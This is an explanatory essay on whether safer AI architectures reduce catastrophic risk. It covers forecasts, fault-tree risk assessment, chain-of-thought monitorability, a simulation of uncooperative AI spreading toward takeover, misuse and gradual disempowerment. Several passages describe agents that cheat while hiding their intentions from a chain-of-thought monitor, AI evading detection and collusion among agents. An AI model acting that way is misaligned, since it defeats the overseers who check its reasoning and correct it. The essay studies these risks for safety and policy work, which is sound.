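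The table shows group medians for five of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the numbers in a row need not be consistent with each other the way one person's estimates would have to be.

| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
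| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle? | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Will a capable language model exist that never describes violence, whatever the input? | 10% | 8% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

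Among the questions with answers due by 2030, the one about alignment researchers was the most valuable to the concerned group, but it would remove only 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty. The question about superforecasters was the most valuable to the sceptics, at 1.2%. Each group would be moved most by a change of mind among people it already trusted, but this does not show what evidence would change those people's minds. The METR question was expected to do the most to bring the two sides together, narrowing a gap of 22.7 percentage points by 1.2 points in a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

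None of the 37 questions names an architecture in its title. The last two in the table come closest, but they are about whether a safety property has been achieved, not which design would achieve it. The question about violence required the model to withstand deliberate attempts to break it and also required a theoretical argument, much as guaranteed safe AI requires a proof. A "yes" to either question would greatly reassure the concerned group but would not change the median sceptic's view at all.

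The same formula can estimate the value of a question about design. A forecaster who puts the risk at 25% might see an even chance that developers will adopt some safer design. If she believed that the design cut the risk tenfold, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim for language agents, her estimates would be 4.5% with it and 45% without it. Learning whether developers had adopted it would remove 22% of her uncertainty, far more than any question in the study did for the median member of either group. If she thought the design cut the risk by only a third, from 30% to 20%, the answer would remove 1.2%, slightly less than the METR question did for the median concerned participant. Asking forecasters for these two conditional estimates would be an easy way to find out whether they believe claims of very large reductions.

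A question about the risk if companies build Scientist AI would need careful wording. Rosenberg and colleagues note that their participants could have read the conditional questions in two ways. Someone asked about the risk if governments regulate AI might consider only the effects of regulation, or might also reason that governments would regulate only after something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have included such indirect evidence. If forecasters did the same for Scientist AI, a low estimate might mean only that companies willing to build it would be cautious in other ways too. To compare the designs, forecasters have to imagine the same companies, with the same habits, building each one.

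Most claims about unbuilt designs rest on long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics treat with caution. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader wrote that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of the argument for AI risk to persuade people with a good record of prediction is strong evidence against it. But superforecasters earned their record mostly on political questions settled within two years. In an earlier tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters' larger error about mathematical ability does not show that they were wrong about extinction.

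### How engineers estimate accidents that have not happened

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a severe accident before they build a reactor, and American regulators require such an analysis for new designs. In this method, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, engineers calculate the chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, because nobody could run enough copies of a new reactor to measure how often they melt down.

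Analysts begin with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a broken pipe, and trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. For each system they draw a *fault tree*, with the system's failure at the top and branches showing which combinations of smaller failures could cause it. If any one of several smaller failures would be enough, their probabilities roughly add. If all of them have to happen, and they are independent, their probabilities multiply.

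Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years and then depends on emergency pumps. Design A has three pumps that share one power supply. Design B has two pumps, each with its own supply. One working pump is enough. A pump fails to start one time in 100, and a power supply fails one time in 1,000.

- Design A loses cooling if the shared supply fails or all three pumps fail: 0.001 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.001.
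- Design B loses cooling only if both lines fail, and a line fails if either its pump or its supply does: (0.01 + 0.001)² ≈ 0.00012.

Since the reactor needs its emergency pumps once in ten years, the core would overheat about once in 10,000 years of operation with design A and once in 83,000 with design B. The tree also shows where to make improvements. A fourth pump would barely reduce the risk of design A, because nearly all of it comes from the shared supply.

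The first full study of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work, which examined two American reactors of different types. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

In 1978 a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. The committee considered the method sound and recommended that regulators use it more widely, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. It could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

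Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. It had identified the kind of accident that occurred, even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the total risk.

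Later experience suggests that the 1975 estimate was too low, at least for the world as a whole. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, power reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 2,900 reactor-years, seven times the estimate. The comparison is rough because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup power equipment. But fault trees underestimate risk when they miss shared causes like this one.

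### What is missing for AI

Engineers know how often a pump fails because they have tested and used thousands of similar pumps. The closest equivalent for AI might be the rate at which a monitor misses bad behaviour. But that rate can change completely from one model to the next, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in one of OpenAI's tests.

AI designs also change quickly. A reactor stays much the same for decades, so an analysis done before construction still applies once the reactor is running. AI companies replace their models within months and keep changing the training and the software around them. An assessment of a language agent like those in Smallville would have been of little use for judging the agents that companies were selling two years later.

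The greatest difficulty is that nobody has a reliable list of the ways an advanced AI system could fail. Nuclear engineers know that a severe accident almost always involves an overheated core, so they can work backwards from it. A fault tree for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face incident would probably have treated the agents as separate, because OpenAI had intended to isolate them. Unlike a pump, a hostile AI system might also look for a combination of failures that its designers overlooked.

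Some researchers have tried to adapt the method so that it relies less on precise numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), guides assessors through an AI system's abilities and the ways each could lead to harm. The assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. Others can then see which guesses affect the result most, although the failure rates are still missing.

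Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and decline to score failures or estimate a probability of extinction. They trace paths from a first failure, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to a disaster from which humanity cannot recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, since proof that an AI system can cause serious disruption, for example, does not show that recovery would be impossible. They also write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as a subtraction, but acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

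Their approach is still useful for comparing designs. A readable chain of thought might help people stop a harmful plan early, but would do little to help them recover afterwards. Someone who claims that it halves every part of the risk would have to explain how. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, blocking one path to harm reduces the total risk only if the same harm does not then occur by another.

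Simulation is another way to study systems that do not exist yet. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a model in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new ones. Some of these systems cooperate with people and others do not. In the model, people and cooperative systems improve the tools for monitoring AI, but they sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which is called leakage. Uncooperative systems produce more of their own kind and get better at avoiding detection.

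With EleutherAI's best guesses for the inputs, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to those inputs lead to a complete takeover. This 25% is a share of the work, not a probability of catastrophe, and is unrelated to Carlsmith's 25%. EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and the uncooperative share stayed low permanently in some runs and kept rising in others.

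A much simpler calculation shows how a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose each uncooperative system leads to two more in the next round of development, and people find and fix a constant share of them. If they fix 55%, the number falls by a tenth each round, because 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, and after 20 rounds about an eighth as many remain. If they fix only 45%, the number grows by a tenth each round and is nearly seven times as large after 20. A design that made bad behaviour only slightly harder to detect could therefore cause the number of uncooperative systems to grow instead of shrink.

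The result depends heavily on how fast uncooperative systems reproduce, and current data contain almost no information about that rate. According to EleutherAI, nearly all uncooperative behaviour today is leakage, because such systems cannot yet sustain themselves without people. The simulation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting what will happen.

EleutherAI recommends that developers keep old models and test them again whenever better tools for detecting bad behaviour appear. If new tools keep finding problems that earlier audits missed, present audits are probably missing many too. Researchers could also use this method to compare models that reason in text with models that reason in hidden numbers. If later audits found many more overlooked problems in one group, that would be evidence about the design that a single round of testing could not provide.

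### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor support their objection to these figures by examining how a forecaster could justify them to someone who doubts them. Past events are no guide, because none is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids by combining physics with a record of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or how governments respond to it, which leaves AI forecasters with only their personal judgement.

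Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is a weak reason to trust her estimates of AI risk, because skill in predicting elections may not extend to AI, and even a very long record gives almost no evidence of skill at estimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. A 95% chance of telling which was better would require about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks many times over without anyone noticing.

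These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters are assumed to predict different events, so luck affects their scores differently. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than anyone will make about AI disasters, but the reduction shows that direct comparisons can be much more reliable than the separate figures.

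Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose a higher figure.

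Critics have replied that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, the belief that the risk is small enough to ignore is also unjustified, and a government that does nothing is relying on some such belief. Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly on political grounds. They think a state needs reasons that its citizens can reasonably accept before it limits what they may do, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Someone who thinks governments have an equal duty to protect people from uncertain dangers will not accept this.

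Writing estimates down as numbers also makes vague claims easier to question, though it doesn't make the estimates more trustworthy. For example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's calculations made it easier to question their own phrase "very substantially".

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A laboratory choosing between two designs does not have to justify its choice to the public as a government must justify a ban, and it mainly needs to know which design is safer.

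### Can a ranking be right when the numbers are wrong?

Risk estimates can be far too high or too low and still rank two designs correctly, if the errors affect both in the same way. For example, if published estimates are ten times too high for every kind of AI, the design with the lower estimate is still the safer one.

But even an error in a shared assumption can change which design is safer. In the reactor example, design B was about eight times safer than design A. If every pump and power supply fails ten times as often as the engineers thought, design A loses cooling in 1.1% of the cases where it needs its emergency pumps, and design B in 1.2%. Design B is now slightly worse because it has only two pumps, which matters more when pumps are unreliable.

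An omission that affects only one design is more dangerous. Suppose design B's two power supplies are in the same basement, and a flood disables both in one of every 500 emergencies. Design A's single supply is on higher ground. Design B now loses cooling about 0.21% of the time, twice as often as design A, and more accurate pump measurements would not reveal this.

Rankings of AI designs are most credible when the designs are nearly identical. Suppose two language models have the same training and abilities, but one does its long reasoning in readable text and the other can also do it in hidden numbers. The second could carry out almost any harmful plan that the first could, and it could also plan without leaving a record. The first should therefore be at least as safe whether the risk from such systems is 0.1% or 20%, so ranking them doesn't require knowing the probability of catastrophe.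 This argument would fail if people trusted the readable text too much and gave that model more power.

There is no such shortcut for comparing Scientist AI with a language agent. The main danger with Scientist AI is that training might favour a predictor that underestimates harm, while the main danger with a language agent is that the sentences in its files might not control what it does. Ranking the two requires judging how likely each failure is, so the ranking is no more reliable than those estimates. The same is true of comparing one powerful system with a network of limited agents, since only the network can fail through collusion.

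A ranking also leaves out how much safer the better design is. If the median sceptic and the median concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's study agreed that a particular design would halve the risk, the reduction in percentage points would still be about 170 times as large for the concerned participant. If the design had almost no drawbacks, both would probably recommend it. If it made AI systems half as capable, they might agree that it was safer but disagree about whether to use it.

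## Whether a safer design would be adopted, and the risks it would leave

A design could work exactly as its supporters hope and still not be adopted, because developers who agree that it is safer may build something else that costs less or does more. Even if every developer chose it, people could still use it to do harm, or could hand so much work to well-behaved systems that they lost control of their own affairs.

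### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. It can be zero, or negative if the safer design is also more useful. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares designs on four criteria, two about safety and two about what the developer gives up.

- *Outer alignment*: if the system really pursued the objective its developers train it on, would they like the result?
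- *Inner alignment*: does training produce a system that pursues this objective?
- *Training competitiveness*: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train the system this way without losing the whole lead?
- *Performance competitiveness*: could the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI to do?

The agent that flipped the Lego brick failed on outer alignment because it did exactly what its scoring formula rewarded. The agents that hoarded keys failed on inner alignment because they learned a different goal from the one their training rewarded. Building nothing would meet both safety criteria, but Hubinger rejects that proposal because everyone else would keep building AI as before.

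Extra training takes money and time before release. A company six months ahead of its rivals can use a safer training method that takes four months longer and still release first, but a company three months ahead cannot. Weak performance loses the developer customers for as long as the system is on sale. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which applies both the training-cost and performance criteria to AI systems that only make predictions, treats a low alignment tax as necessary for reducing existential risk at all.

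### Would developers accept a system without agency?

Microscope AI, one of the designs Hubinger compares, has much in common with Scientist AI. Developers would train a network to predict, then use interpretability tools to check that it pursues no goals and to extract what it has learned. People would make the decisions. Hubinger expected the training to be competitive because predictors such as GPT-2 were already successful, although nobody knew how much it would cost to extract their knowledge.

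He was much less sure about performance. Better-informed people might be enough for a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, because a human's salary is small compared with the stakes. They would not be enough for controlling a robot's fingers, or for millions of minor decisions that nobody could afford to pay people to make.

Scientist AI would answer questions directly, so users would not have to extract its knowledge. But training it could cost more than Hubinger assumed for microscope AI. A developer would have to label a vast amount of text, train the model from scratch instead of building on an existing language model, and give up the usual kind of reinforcement learning.

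Since 2020 the leading companies have given their AI systems more agency, and their products make the small decisions that microscope AI would leave to people. The main effort to build a Scientist AI is at a nonprofit. This pattern is good evidence that customers value agency, but weaker evidence that they would reject a powerful system without it, since they have not yet been offered one.

Companies might accept Scientist AI more readily as a guardrail, because they could keep their agents and add a check on each action. The main drawbacks would then be the expense of running the checker and the interruptions from its false alarms. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, an agent has a 36% chance of finishing a 50-step task without interruption (0.98⁵⁰). At 0.1%, the chance is 95%. Customers would probably switch off a guardrail that interrupted two tasks in three, but they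 might tolerate one that interrupted one in twenty.

### Would developers keep reasoning readable?

Developers are already making this choice, so there is more evidence. Models got better at hard problems when they wrote out their reasoning, so at first the safer option did not reduce performance. Once developers can improve a model by training on the written reasoning itself or by replacing some of it with hidden reasoning, keeping the safer option means giving up that improvement.

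*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes experiments in which agents were rewarded partly on what a monitor found in their chain of thought. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they still often cheated but hid their intentions. Because this is hard to detect, the paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training strongly on the chain of thought.

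Avoiding hidden reasoning could require a larger increase in computing power. If the 50–90% savings in computing power that Kahn mentioned for looped models applied to leading systems, an ordinary model would need two to ten times as much computing power to match a looped one. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they apply to those systems. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by a co-author of a paper on policy options, lists the size of these savings among the main questions for researchers.

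The record on adoption is mixed so far. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends architectures that need text for long reasoning, until researchers have other ways to see as much of what a model is doing. The recommendation applies only when all else is equal, so it doesn't cover the difficult case where hidden reasoning is cheaper. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues described monitorability as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy and released many of their tests for others to use. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

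OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability. The company did keep a chain of thought in the model, and it is unclear how much of the decline was its choice.

### Customers, competitors and governments

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected governments, companies and consumers to favour systems that can explain themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to work against this. They argue that AI will come to make better and faster decisions than people, so companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to companies that give it up.

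Both could be right, but about different harms. A business loses money if an agent deletes its files, so it will pay for a more reliable one. A global catastrophe would harm that business whichever product it had bought. Customers therefore have a strong reason to demand products that work properly, but much less reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe.

Customers also have to be able to see what they are choosing. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in one of its tools but does not provide it to customers' own programs. OpenAI has many customers even though it provides only summaries.

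Showing customers a model's chain of thought could make it less reliable evidence for the people checking the model. The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing chains of thought, because developers might then feel pressure to make them presentable, and a cleaned-up version is less useful to a monitor.

Regulators and outside researchers also lack information about how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish four indicators: whether the reasoning is in natural language, whether it is faithful, how much bad behaviour a monitor detects, and how much better monitoring works when the monitor reads the chain of thought as well as watching actions. It audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four.

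Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report how much sequential processing their models can do without writing anything, and to have outsiders verify the figures. The reports would cover internal prototypes, partly because an architecture is easier to abandon early in its development. Companies would also publish how they intend to trade performance against monitorability. These measures would be voluntary, and they would not reduce what a company gives up by choosing a safer design.

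An agreement among developers could reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting a safer design, because competitors would accept the same restrictions. Developers would have to decide what the agreement should require. One proposal in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* is that laboratories should use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Developers could choose any architecture that met this standard. A critic replied that the argument over whether a model had passed would come after many people had worked hard on it and wanted to release it. Retraining would be extremely expensive, so the company would tend to interpret doubtful results in the model's favour. The critic wanted developers also to promise not to train models that reason in hidden states.

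Another reply was that companies would give up an architecture more readily once they had clear evidence against it. The critic feared that the evidence would come too late. Suppose the amount of reasoning a model can do without text doubles with each generation of ordinary models and triples with each generation of looped ones. After one generation, the looped model can do 1.5 times as much as the ordinary one, a gap that could have many causes. After four, it can do about five times as much, but by then the company may depend on the looped architecture.

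A law could make such a promise binding if it clearly defined the forbidden design. Another participant in the discussion thought this would be feasible for networks that can do unlimited processing between words, because that property has a precise mathematical definition. It would be much harder for ordinary models whose text gradually becomes unreadable. A national law would also give developers in other countries an advantage if hidden reasoning were much cheaper.

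Making readable models cheaper would help wherever developers are, and would not require them to trust each other. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* recommends research on this. Its author still leans towards using policy to try to preserve readable reasoning, but has become less confident and sees a real risk that this would backfire.

### Easier to align, easier to misuse

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents may be easier to align and argues that this makes them more dangerous. If it is easier to give an AI system any goal, it is also easier to give it a harmful one. Terrorists, criminals and governments that want to control their populations have reasons to give AI systems harmful goals, and even a mistaken belief that this had become easy would encourage them. Readable plans could encourage them too, because an organisation that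 wanted to make a biological weapon might hesitate to use an AI system that could make unexpected errors, but go ahead if it could check the system's reasoning.

Yum thinks the harm would probably outweigh the benefits. A biological weapon could cause human extinction, but no benefit of AI would guarantee humanity's survival. A new system for detecting cancer needs testing and approval, while criminals can use a new tool immediately. Yum also doubts that restrictions on access or built-in refusals would hold for long, because people steal software and find prompts that get around refusals.

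Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that the right comparison is with a world where AI research continues at its normal rate without any alignment strategy. Surveillance and cancer detection would improve in that world too, because they depend on progress in computer vision and language models. Yum's list of bad outcomes also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, the danger that language agents are supposed to reduce. Yum had argued that misaligned systems often do little harm, citing examples such as a translation program that garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people worry about agents that competently pursue the wrong aim, and that the failures of simple programs are weak evidence about such agents.

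The disagreement depends on how large each risk is to begin with. If a forecaster puts the risk from loss of control at 6% and the risk from misuse at 4%, a tenfold cut in the first removes 5.4 percentage points, so the risk from misuse would have to rise to 9.4% to cancel the benefit. If the starting figures are 1% for loss of control and 9% for misuse, a rise in the risk from misuse to 9.9% would be enough.

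Neither philosopher estimates these quantities, and Yum does not conclude that people should avoid language agents altogether. His argument is strongest where the difficulty of controlling AI holds malicious people back, and weaker where they mainly lack a sufficiently capable model, because a new way of giving AI goals would not provide one.

Other designs raise the same problem. An honest predictor could help someone design a disease. LawZero's guardrail is meant to block such answers, but a person with a copy of the whole system could remove it. Some forms of guaranteed safe AI protect better against misuse. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens is a barrier to a terrorist as well as to a rogue AI, as long as nobody has tampered with the machine.

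### Losing influence without a rogue system

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe they call gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system has to deceive anyone or seize power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose most of that income, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

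States similarly depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has historically encouraged them to provide education and extend political rights. A state that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens could try to protect their position through the law, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Culture might change too. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, which has limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could spread them without that limit.

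The early stages might be pleasant. People's total income might double, for example, while the economy grows tenfold. Their share of all income would then have fallen by four fifths, and if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy, people might eventually struggle to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but give no number for it in their summary. They accept that shares or state payments could keep people comfortable for some time, though with less and less say over what the economy does. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable if the institutions behind the progress are decaying, because chip factories and power grids need a functioning economy. The outcome also depends on whether people use their votes and property to protect their influence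 while they still have enough of both.

Carlsmith's estimate does not include this route, because his premises require AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. Most of the safer designs also have little effect on it, because they are meant to stop a system from acting against its owner's wishes, and here every system might do exactly what its owner wants. Readable plans let a person check one decision, but not millions an hour. A very trustworthy AI could even speed up the process, because companies would have fewer reasons to keep people involved.

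A predictor that leaves decisions to people would help preserve their role if companies were willing to wait for them to decide. Kaplan's voting members and Goertzel's shared governance more directly address who controls AI. Both would need to keep their human participants influential after the AI agents became much more capable than people.

### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

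The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne begin *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further. It would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
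2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to decide which premise is false.

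Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of a failure stays at 1% a year, a failure becomes 99% likely within about 460 years. If the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is about 9.5%. The three philosophers doubt that the risk could keep falling this way. Safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage. Even if AI improved defences as fast as it increased the danger, the defences would sometimes fall behind. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but not to treat one on this scale as certain.

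The second premise is more doubtful, because it concerns only the first failure. A bad fall usually ends a climb, but other developers may carry on after one AI system fails. Suppose that without safety measures one disaster kills 10,000 people in 2030 and another kills a million in 2040. If safety measures prevent only the 2030 disaster, the first failure is now the one in 2040, which kills a hundred times as many people, but the measures have still saved 10,000 lives.

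Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that people should save the village, but reply that an early AI disaster might serve as a warning and prevent later ones. This reply has some force in the example with dates, because stopping the 2030 disaster would increase the expected number of deaths if that disaster had more than a 1% chance of preventing the one in 2040. But that assumes the safety measures don't make the later disaster less likely. If they reduce its probability at least as much as the warning would have, they save lives overall.

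The third premise is true of some safety measures but not others. It is true of a guardrail that persuades a company to give its agents more power, which is like the chalk in the climbing analogy. Strict limits on what each agent can do, such as those in Drexler's bounded services, may instead keep the system's power down. The three philosophers accept that handles fixed to the rock could be worth having, because the climber can grab them as she falls.

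They are less hopeful about measures that only limit the damage, partly because such measures might make the date of a failure less predictable. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years before a failure, so that a failure after ten years causes 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after five years or fifteen, the average wait is still ten years, but the expected damage is 125 units.

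The argument therefore applies to a design that mainly makes developers confident enough to build and use much more powerful systems, while the remaining chance of failure stays about the same. It does not show that a safer architecture would be harmful in general.

### Safety designs that speed up AI

A safer design can also advance AI directly. Hubinger gives the example of STEM AI, a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. Because it would learn nothing about people, it should be less able to deceive them. It might cure diseases, but it could also make advanced AI much easier to build. It could not help align that AI with human wishes, because its safety would depend on it not reasoning about people.

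Light training against a chain-of-thought monitor had a milder effect of this kind, making OpenAI's agents more capable. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that apparent safety would also attract more funding, which could bring a dangerous system sooner.

Suppose a design halves the risk but brings advanced AI forward by five years, and each year of preparation would have reduced the risk by a tenth. Losing those five years multiplies the risk by about 1.7 (1 / 0.9⁵), so the overall risk is only about 15% lower than without the design. If seven years were lost, the risk would be slightly higher than without it.

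The table shows how each proposal could affect the routes to catastrophe, assuming that it works and that developers adopt it.

| Proposal | Loss of control | Misuse | Gradual disempowerment | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language agents | Readable goals and plans could expose a dangerous aim | Could make harmful goals easier to set | Little effect | Cheap, ready-made parts could bring advanced AI sooner |
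| Scientist AI | Has no goals of its own and could check other agents | Guardrail could block harmful answers unless someone removes it | Could leave decisions to people, if companies accept the delay | Could speed up research, including AI research |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Limits forbidden effects where the world model is accurate | Could rule out specific uses and make software harder to attack | Little effect without a specification of human influence | Trust in proofs could lead to wider use |
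| Objective-driven AI | Built-in guardrails could rule out some harmful plans | Whoever writes the objectives could choose harmful ones | Little effect | Better planning would make agents more capable |
| Networks of many agents | No single agent would have enough power, unless agents collude | Private copies could escape shared rules | Votes and shared governance could preserve some human influence | Sharing knowledge could speed up AI |
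| Readable reasoning | Monitors could catch harmful plans | Monitors could notice a user's harmful project | Little effect, because people cannot read enough of it | Could slow progress if hidden reasoning is cheaper |
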